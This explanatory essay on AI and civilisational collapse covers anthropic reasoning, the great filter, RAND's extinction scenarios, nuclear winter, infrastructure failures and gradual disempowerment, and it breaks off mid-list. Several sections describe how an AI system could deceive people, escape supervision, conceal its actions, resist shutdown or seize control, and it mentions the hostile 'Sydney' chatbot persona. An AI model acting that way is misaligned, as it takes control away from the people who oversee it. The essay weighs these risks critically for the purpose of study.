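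Thomas explains the cancellation with an example in which Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. His dog Gemma has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but this time she never barks. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias.

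Unlike a bark, an eruption can kill the person counting. To find out whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where the eruptions cannot hurt her. Jill could have found everyone on Earth dead, but she finds survivors and learns how many eruptions they have lived through, so she can reason about the volcano as Jacob does about his coin. Jack can know all the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas concludes that Jack should make the same estimate as Jill, even though he could never have seen that everyone on Earth was dead.

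The reply also covers events that nobody could survive. A common analogy compares the observer to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, whose catch is little evidence of how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas points out that this depends on where the net came from. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. Similarly, that people still exist after many generations is evidence against frequent fatal eruptions, even though those people could only have found an empty record. Someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should also think that heads is very unlikely.

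### The ages of humanity and of the Earth

The same dispute affects a well-known estimate of natural extinction risk. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall based the estimate on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100 million, the chance would be 99.8 per cent. The age of the species is therefore strong evidence against the higher risk.

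Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried that humanity's long survival might be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low. A species may need a long time before its members can date fossils and ask how old it is. Anyone who asks would then find a long past, even if the risk had been high. They tried to correct for this by counting only the years of survival beyond those needed to reach that stage. If humans needed 190,000 years, for instance, only the last 10,000 would count. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would give a 50 per cent chance of surviving those 10,000 years, so surviving them would be almost no evidence against a risk that high.

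Thomas objects that the correction throws away evidence. It assumes that humans survived long enough to study their own history, although a high extinction rate would have made that very unlikely. It also leaves out the fact that humans have already reached the stage of studying it. If a species survives for 200,000 years, its chance of reaching that stage in that time does not depend on the extinction rate. Including this fact therefore multiplies the probability under every hypothesis by the same number and does not change the comparison. The original calculation stands, and the risk of 1 in 14,000 is still about a million times less well supported than the risk of 1 in 100 million.

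Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the bias in another way, using when the Earth formed. It formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. They reasoned that if cosmic disasters were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen on older planets, before a disaster reached them. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that disasters able to sterilise a planet happen less than about once in a billion years.

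In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent found a different fault in this argument. If disasters strike at a constant rate, planets that formed early and planets that formed late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years. Frequent disasters would reduce the number of civilisations on both groups by the same proportion, so we cannot infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument works only for disasters that can also prevent a planet from forming, which excludes asteroid impacts.

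Kent's objection is weaker for vacuum decay, because vacuum decay could prevent a planet from forming and Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the formation date mainly for that case. Working within their model of vacuum decay, Thomas finds that they were too cautious. Tegmark and Bostrom's method puts the average time between such events at no less than 2.5 billion years, with 95 per cent confidence. The ordinary calculation from the age of the universe, without correcting for survival, gives a minimum of 4.5 billion.

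### What a defender can still argue

A defender of the shadow can refuse to count survival as evidence, arguing that nobody could have observed anything else. Doing so removes the first row of the volcano table and leaves only the row that favours the higher chance. But it also leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone picks at random between two six-chamber revolvers, one with one bullet and one with five, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and survives. If they had to play again and had learned nothing from surviving, they would not care which gun they used. Yet 72 per cent of people who keep the same gun will survive the second round, compared with 28 per cent of those who switch.

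A better defence appeals to the size of the universe. If there are billions of inhabited planets, somebody will survive 11 periods whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, so the existence of survivors is weak evidence for either figure. If observers should also reason as if they were picked at random from everyone at the same stage of a planet's history, the first row of the table drops out and the shadow returns. This result depends heavily on the choice of group, and nobody has a clear rule for whether "the same stage" means the same number of years since the planet formed, since life began or since the first language. If the group also includes people who lived before an eruption wiped out their descendants, survival counts as evidence again, but this wider group brings in other disputed effects.

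Under another way of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis is more probable the more observers it predicts. More people survive on safer planets, so the assumption restores the first row and the shadow disappears. Thomas does not rely on it. He holds that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances. If a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads, they should be 50 per cent confident in heads, even if the result will decide how many people ever live. He concedes that philosophers will dispute this. Someone who did not yet know which person they were, and then found out, would have a reason to favour worlds with few people, and this can conflict with matching beliefs to known chances.

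Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that observers are more likely to live in the safer kinds of world, but argues that even the safest may be dangerous. In his example, every Earth-like planet has a 50% chance of being sterilised in any 100 million years. About one planet in 35 trillion would last as long as the Earth has, and its inhabitants could easily mistake their luck for safety. He adds that if the danger builds up over time, like the pressure in a balloon, a small human action could set off a disaster that is long overdue. This is a reason for care with the climate, his main concern, but it has little bearing on AI, because no hidden AI catastrophe has been building up in nature for billions of years. His argument also needs evidence other than the Earth's long survival that all habitable planets are so dangerous.

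### Why collapse is easier to see than extinction

Most of this dispute matters little for civilisational collapse, because a collapse leaves survivors and usually ruins. Archaeologists could have learned of the fall of the Maya cities or Angkor from buildings and sediment had nobody escaped. Even on the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, survivors' records understate the frequency of collapses by at most a factor of 1/q, where q is the chance that someone able to study the past remains after a collapse. If q is 99 per cent, the error is at most about 1 per cent.

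The record of collapse has much larger gaps for ordinary reasons, such as floods burying settlements and conquerors burning archives. Ćirković and colleagues distinguish these losses from the anthropic shadow, and historians can partly correct for them by digging elsewhere or using another kind of evidence. If the false alarms of 1979 or 1983 had led to a war between nuclear powers, people would probably have survived to record it, so the absence of such a war is close to ordinary evidence.

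Human extinction caused by AI would leave no one to record it, so the anthropic shadow could matter there. But even if our survival counts as evidence, the relevant record is only a few years long, so it is only weak evidence against even a 10 per cent yearly risk. The long histories behind the dispute don't help either, because billions of years without AI provide no evidence about how dangerous it is. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not in general apply to disasters that depend on human technology.

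### The silent sky

Other civilisations, if any exist, could provide what the Earth's history lacks: many cases seen from outside, as Jill sees Jack's planet. Astronomers have searched for radio signals, laser pulses and the waste heat of giant structures for more than 60 years and found none. In *Beware future filters* (2010), the economist Robin Hanson notes that more than 10^20 visible stars are billions of years old, yet none has produced a civilisation that visibly spread between the stars. Something must prevent this at nearly all of them, and he calls the combined obstacles the great filter. The obstacles may lie in humanity's past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or in its future. If the filter cuts the odds by a factor of 10^20, and only a tenth of it on a logarithmic scale (a factor of 100) is still ahead, humanity's chance of spreading is at most 1 in 100.

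In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the obstacle ahead. He assumes that every technical civilisation develops AI early, and that AI advances much faster than space travel. A civilisation would then face the danger while it still lived on one planet, with no colony to survive a disaster. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett infers that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years.

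He checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in our galaxy that are transmitting at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of planets per system that are suitable for life. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and an advanced technical civilisation appears. L is the number of years such a civilisation transmits. Garrett estimates the product of the first three terms at 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the next three at 0.1, so N = 0.01 × L. If L is 100 to 200 years, only one or two civilisations are transmitting at any time, and astronomers would probably have missed them.

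The silent sky only weakly supports the theory, because other assumptions explain the silence equally well. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller for the chances of life and intelligence. If the product of those three terms were one in a million, each civilisation could transmit for a million years and the Galaxy would still usually contain none but ours. The equation also has no term for AI, so a short L could equally result from nuclear war without AI, or from civilisations giving up radio.

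*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) builds on Hanson's remark that the disaster ahead cannot be a hostile superintelligence, because "that should be visible". A machine capable of replacing its makers could also build spacecraft and spread after they died, so the galaxy would fill with machines instead of living things. On this argument, the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect it to be this kind of AI. People who are sure that such AI is the main danger should conclude that few civilisations ever got as far as ours.

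Garrett himself writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the Galaxy. His theory could still hold if the machines were destroyed too, as they might be in a nuclear war, but this would have to happen almost every time. His optimistic figures imply one new technical civilisation in the Galaxy every century, or ten million in a billion years. If each had a one in a million chance of leaving machines that spread, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000.

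The objection assumes that the machines would want to spread and that astronomers would notice them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the second assumption. It argues that a civilisation with AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out probes or archives, if only to preserve its knowledge, but these could be too quiet to detect. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* mentions another possibility, that machines which reached the Earth would have left nobody here to see them. This is another case of the anthropic shadow, and Thomas's reply applies here too, because the absence of any arrivals is evidence that such machines are rare or slow.

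Reasoning about one's place among observers can also make the future look worse. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied the self-indication assumption to the great filter. If the main obstacle comes late, many civilisations reach our stage before they fail, so the assumption favours a late filter and suggests that the danger is still ahead. *SIA won't doom you*, a reply, objects that this argument ignores timing, because it doesn't account for the Galaxy's age, which is roughly known. Anyone who adopts the assumption to get rid of the anthropic shadow still has to deal with Grace's argument.

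Garrett's *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), published a year after his paper on AI, offers an explanation of the silence that doesn't require civilisations to die out. They may last a long time but use technology we can detect only briefly. He assumes that a technology improves a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, between becoming detectable to us and being replaced by something we can't detect. A civilisation is then detectable for about 500 years if technology doubles in power every 25 years, and for about 20 years if AI shortens the doubling time to one year. With a window of 100 to 200 years, the equation again gives one or two detectable civilisations. The silence is therefore about as likely if AI made civilisations undetectable as if AI destroyed them.

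A collapse followed by recovery would explain the silence poorly in any case, because L counts all the years that a civilisation spends transmitting, including those after it rebuilds. If each civilisation transmitted for ten periods of 200 years, separated by collapses, L would be 2,000 years, and Garrett's 2024 formula would predict about 20 transmitting civilisations instead of two. L is short enough for Garrett's explanation only if almost no civilisation recovers from a collapse caused by AI.

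## Scenario studies of a sudden AI catastrophe

The Earth's history and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations provide little evidence about AI, so some researchers try to work out how a catastrophe could happen. In a scenario study, they describe a sequence of events and check each step against what experts know about weapons, diseases, crops or power grids. Such a study can show that a route to disaster exists, or that something blocks it, but it does not measure how likely the disaster is.

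A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. Readers of a vivid story about AI can easily make the same mistake. The Federation of American Scientists therefore treats its worst-case scenarios as stress tests to help find where societies are least prepared, and does not try to determine how likely they are.

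### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining three threats: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate manipulation. They considered only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

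The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, gives the report's conclusion as "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

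The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of people. These percentages assume that the disease reaches everyone. If 1 per cent of people avoided infection, 82 million would survive however deadly it was. Vermeer believes that nearly total lethality is probably achievable, so he thinks the main obstacle for an AI system would be reaching the communities that would isolate themselves.

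Climate manipulation came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

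Secrecy would be difficult on that scale. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Vermeer's figure is more than 10,000 times as large. However, emissions had been rising for about five years before the scientists published their finding.

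The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- an aim of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last requirement is a severe constraint at present. If a pandemic killed most people, the power stations and data centres that AI needs would almost certainly shut down, leaving the system unable to pursue the survivors. The team also concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

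In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave a similar list for loss of control. AI would have to become much better at planning far ahead on its own, escaping supervision, concealing what it does, getting into systems that control things in the real world, and stopping people from switching it off. Both lists include access and concealment. But loss of control doesn't require AI to aim for extinction or to be able to run without people, so it could become possible well before extinction does.

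RAND's hypothesis is hard to refute because it includes the word "conclusively". The team could describe a pandemic that might kill everyone, but could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, so the scenario did not count as a refutation. The study also leaves out any method nobody has thought of, and it mostly examines the three threats one at a time. The team acknowledges that an attacker could combine them, in which case no single threat would have to kill everyone.

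Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would be useful even if AI never became dangerous. He does not conclude that governments should stop AI development, because he thinks people value its likely benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain danger.

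### Nuclear winter

The RAND team deliberately left out collapse. "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us," Vermeer writes in Scientific American. The team's reassuring finding about nuclear weapons therefore does not apply to collapse. If a machine's false alarm led to a nuclear war, billions of people could survive but lose most of their governments, cities and food supply.

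Most of the deaths in a nuclear war might come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the air, and its effect would depend mainly on how high it rose. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, explains that soot in the lower atmosphere soon falls or washes out in rain, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the land.

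*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites estimates that Xia and colleagues published in 2022. They fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year after a war. In the version shown here, countries stop trading food, people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock, and governments share out food to keep as many people alive as possible. In the case with the most soot, people also eat all the food that households now waste. The first three rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia that also includes attacks on China.

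| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food | Left alive, out of 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 5.7 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.1 billion | 1.3 billion |

The last column subtracts both kinds of death from the 2010 population of the countries in the study. It may count some deaths twice, in which case more people would survive. A war with 250 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could kill more than a tenth of humanity. The largest war could kill about four-fifths, yet the 1.3 billion survivors would outnumber the world's population in 1800. RAND's 99.99 per cent lethal disease would leave about 820,000 survivors. If numbers then grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would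 return to today's 8.2 billion about 185 years after the war, or about 925 years after the disease.

How governments behaved would matter as much as the soot. Even without a war, if all countries stopped trading food, about 5 per cent of people (some 350 million) would go without food in the model. Yet with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally worldwide, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals. Xia and colleagues thought such sharing unlikely. They left out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, and emergency foods such as seaweed, which could make it milder.

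Scientists disagree about how much soot would form and spread. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted much less. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that university scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgement. This is a reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but it does not show which side is right about how a modern city burns.

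The National Academies' committee found that each step from nuclear explosion to famine adds uncertainty, and it produced no casualty estimates of its own. It proposed more realistic war scenarios for future studies. The largest uses 2,000 warheads, because states would probably use only about half of their arsenals. That is fewer than half as many warheads as in the largest scenario in Xia and colleagues' study. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

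Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, still considers much higher death tolls possible. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a summary by Stanford University's CISAC of a lecture he gave in October, reports that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, which would approach the population of the planet. Other effects are small by comparison. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that damage to the ozone layer could cause more than 75,000 additional deaths in some scenarios.

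A famine on this scale would not be enough to cause extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone predicting extinction must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, not just why the disaster would be enormous. In Xia and colleagues' model, for example, Australia could still feed its population after the largest war, because its wheat harvest would suffer little. The RAND team did think a collapse could make a later extinction more likely, because a small population without modern industry would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

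### Pandemics short of extinction

A pandemic could cause a collapse at a far lower death rate than those RAND considered. A disease that infected half of humanity and killed a fifth of those infected would kill 820 million people. Governments might survive this, as most European states survived the Black Death, which killed a larger share of their people. But medieval farmers grew most of their own food, whereas cities today depend on drivers, engineers and power station staff, who might die or stay at home.

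Covid-19 was too mild to test whether a pandemic could cause civilisational collapse. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 per cent of humanity. It cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but food and electricity remained available almost everywhere. The Federation's worst case is a pandemic that spreads faster than health authorities can detect and respond to it. It notes that AI can supply information but that making a biological weapon still requires materials and practical laboratory skill.

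### Failures of power, food and communications

Modern societies could also lose essential services without a war or a pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that food, water, energy, trade and finance depend closely on one another and have little spare capacity, so even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from the explosions. A large cyberattack or a faulty AI controller might set off a similar chain of failures. Past blackouts give some idea of how fast societies recover.

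| Blackout | People in the affected area | Time to restore power |
|---|---|---|
| Northern and eastern India, 2012 | About 620 million | About a day |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | About 50 million | Up to four days in the United States, longer in parts of Ontario |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million | Less than a day |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | About 11 months |

The Indian blackout covered an area where nearly a tenth of humanity lived, but it caused nothing close to a collapse. Engineers could restart the first three grids quickly because most of the equipment was intact. In Puerto Rico, however, Hurricane Maria had destroyed much of the network. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated that all the storm's effects together caused 2,975 excess deaths in the following months, or about one person in 1,100. Public order did not break down,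 partly because the mainland sent repair crews, generators and food.

Deliberate attacks on Ukraine's grid are closer to what an AI-assisted attacker might do. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers, and staff restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. Russian missiles and drones did far more damage, knocking out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity between March and May 2024, equal to half of the country's peak demand the previous winter. Ukraine has kept functioning by using rolling blackouts, making constant repairs and importing electricity from its neighbours.

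Communications have usually recovered within days or weeks. A failed update at the Canadian company Rogers in July 2022 cut off more than 12 million customers, along with many card payments and emergency calls, for about a day. Tonga waited five weeks for a ship to repair its undersea cable after a volcanic eruption in January 2022. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the Federation of American Scientists says cost more than $10 billion, nearly erased the network of the shipping company Maersk. The company rebuilt it in about ten days, partly because a power cut had kept one office in Ghana offline and preserved the only surviving copy of some essential data.

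Food can become scarce even when harvests are good. In 2007 and 2008 India, Vietnam and other countries restricted rice exports, and the world price roughly tripled within months. The price fell after Japan offered to release rice from its stocks.

These cases suggest that societies can survive the loss of a vital service if the equipment remains intact or outsiders can help. A worldwide failure that destroyed equipment would remove both advantages. In 2024, buyers of large transformers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for delivery, even with factories running normally. Nobody knows how many people would die if a large country had no electricity for a year. In 2008 a US congressman asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, about a novel in which 90 per cent of Americans die within a year of such an attack. Graham said the figure was in the correct range, but acknowledged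 that no country of 300 million people had experienced such a loss.

An AI system that attacked every power grid at once would also cut off its own data centres once their backup fuel ran out. The system would therefore struggle to sustain a long campaign. RAND thought an AI could not easily pursue the survivors of a pandemic for the same reason. This dependence on grid power would not prevent an accident, or stop people from using AI to do lasting damage in a single attack.

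### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on extinction risks, argued in 2025 that RAND had overlooked the main danger. An AI system could first take control, it said, which would require far fewer deaths than killing everyone in one attack, and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent, and led the country to surrender.

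The Observatory also objected that a much more capable system need not be limited to the three threats RAND examined. It might steal money and hire people to do what it could not do itself, or win them over with propaganda. The Observatory accepted that such scenarios are speculative and that calculations can do little to prove or disprove them.

If an AI system had already taken control, two of RAND's four requirements would be much easier to meet. The system would not need to run without people at first, because it could force them to maintain the power stations and build the machines that would replace them. It would also have less need to hide once nobody could stop it. Isolated communities would be a weaker safeguard too, since the system could spend centuries searching for them. RAND's doubts about whether a sudden attack could reach every survivor therefore do not rebut the Observatory's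 argument.

The system would still have to meet the other two requirements, an aim that led it to kill everyone and enough physical power to make people obey. The Observatory does not explain how it would get that power, so its scenario moves the difficulty from killing everyone to taking control. The bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence that taking control would be easy, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb another city, and the Dutch government continued the war from London. Later in 1940 Germany began the bombing campaign that killed about 43,000 British civilians, roughly seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, and Britain did not surrender. Armies from outside also ended Germany's control of the Netherlands after five years. An AI system would have to control at least every country able to resist it, and keep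 that control indefinitely.

The reply is a better argument that AI could disempower people than that it could cause civilisation to collapse. Permanent control by an AI system would be an existential catastrophe even if the system never killed anyone. But as long as it depended on human workers, it would have to keep them fed and their power stations running, so civilisation might not collapse. A failed takeover could do more damage to civilisation than a successful one if people could regain control only by shutting down the networks that supply their food, water and electricity.

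## Arguments that smaller harms could add up to collapse

Some researchers think that AI could bring down a civilisation slowly, as well as through an obvious disaster such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an attack on every power grid. They argue that many smaller harms caused by AI could leave a civilisation too weak to survive a shock it could once have withstood. There is good evidence for several of these harms. The dispute is mostly about whether they accumulate, because societies also repair damage.

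### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as an attack by a superintelligent system. Accumulative risk comes from a series of less severe disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

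Her account of the mechanism draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, for example as a bug in a model that other programs depend on. It spreads to connected systems, and the errors grow as each system builds on another's flawed output. Near a critical threshold, even a small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system. Many AI systems may each disturb a different group of institutions, and these disturbances reinforce one another where they overlap. As the damage builds, society also becomes less able to correct itself.

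Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total does great harm. But her argument lacks the same basis for adding up harms. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, while a company may recover from a cyberattack within weeks. There is also no common unit for adding a cyberattack to a rigged election, whereas scientists can measure all carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes.

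Whether smaller harms add up to collapse depends partly on how much of the damage people repair between disruptions. Suppose a society's capacity to cope with shocks starts at 100 points, one disruption a year removes 5 points, and a loss of 40 would leave the society unable to survive a large blackout. If people repair half of the outstanding damage before the next disruption, the loss never exceeds 10 points, however many years this continues. If they repair only a tenth, the loss passes 40 points in the sixteenth year. The loss levels off at s/r, where s is the damage from each disruption and r is the fraction of outstanding damage that people repair before the next one. Showing that AI poses an accumulative risk therefore requires evidence that repair is slow or getting slower, as well as a long list of harms.

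### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the mechanism with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

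An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do. Failures in other AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

| Step in the scenario | Evidence so far |
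|---|---|
| AI makes propaganda cheap and persuasive | Good for persuasion, but Bales judged in early 2025 that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results |
| Hackers use AI against infrastructure | AI can help attackers, but hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 without today's AI |
| Surveillance spreads and trust falls | Greek and Polish cases show spyware used against politicians or activists, but not how much AI has reduced trust |
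| Nearly 40 per cent of existing jobs disappear | Nothing on this scale has happened |
| The harms make one another worse | Plausible mechanisms, but no measurement for society as a whole |
| One attack blacks out three continents | No precedent |
| The blackouts lead to riots and wars | The largest recent blackouts did not lead to war |
| Nobody can rebuild | No direct evidence |

The evidence is strongest for the individual harms and weakest for the steps that would turn them into a collapse. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the scenario's trigger is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be an enormous disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would better support accumulative risk if it showed a society failing after a shock similar to one it had survived twenty years earlier.

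Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Connections also bring outside help, as when mainland crews repaired Puerto Rico's grid. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, adopt Kasirzadeh's distinction but, citing earlier work, describe permanent collapse as possible but extremely improbable. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is easier to defend, and it still covers civilisational collapse.

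### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a different account of slow harm. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not function without people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

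In the economy, businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would lose much of their power as customers. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI even if their managers disliked the result. Students and employers would also have less reason to invest in skills that a machine might soon have, which would make people even easier to replace.

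Because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, rulers have had a reason to educate their people and grant them rights. Even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated security forces could be in a similar position. But Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less.

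Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which became part of the training data for later models, and people found that a few lines of instructions could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows how a pattern that began in one machine can pass to others through human culture.

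Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may fail to protect people from the economy, and voters may fail to restrain the state, because influence over one system can be used to weaken another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a helpful remedy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would need to go hungry, but citizens would rely on income from a state that no longer needed them.

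This process can end without a collapse or any fall in population. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative form of disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have almost no share of economic and political influence. They also describe an absolute form, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, and they think this could plausibly end in extinction. Only the absolute form would resemble a collapse. The relative form could even be unusually stable, because past regimes eventually failed if they didn't meet basic human needs, while a state run by machines might survive without meeting them.

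Disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. A fall in workers' share of income would therefore be a warning sign, but it would not show that people had lost the ability to change course. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions such as parliaments and courts could keep their formal authority even after people had lost any realistic way to regain their influence.

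### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

In a third version, which Bales calls a polycrisis, AI causes several harms that interact, making the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His argument therefore does not depend on a superintelligent system that tries to seize power from the start.

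The most useful part of his paper for the question of collapse concerns society's capacity to respond to problems. He describes four ways in which AI could reduce it:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Bales draws on the historian Peter Turchin, among others, who argues that people shut out of a wealthy elite may try to overthrow it with popular support.
- Frequent emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. At the peaks of the Covid-19 pandemic, British health services had little capacity left for anything else.
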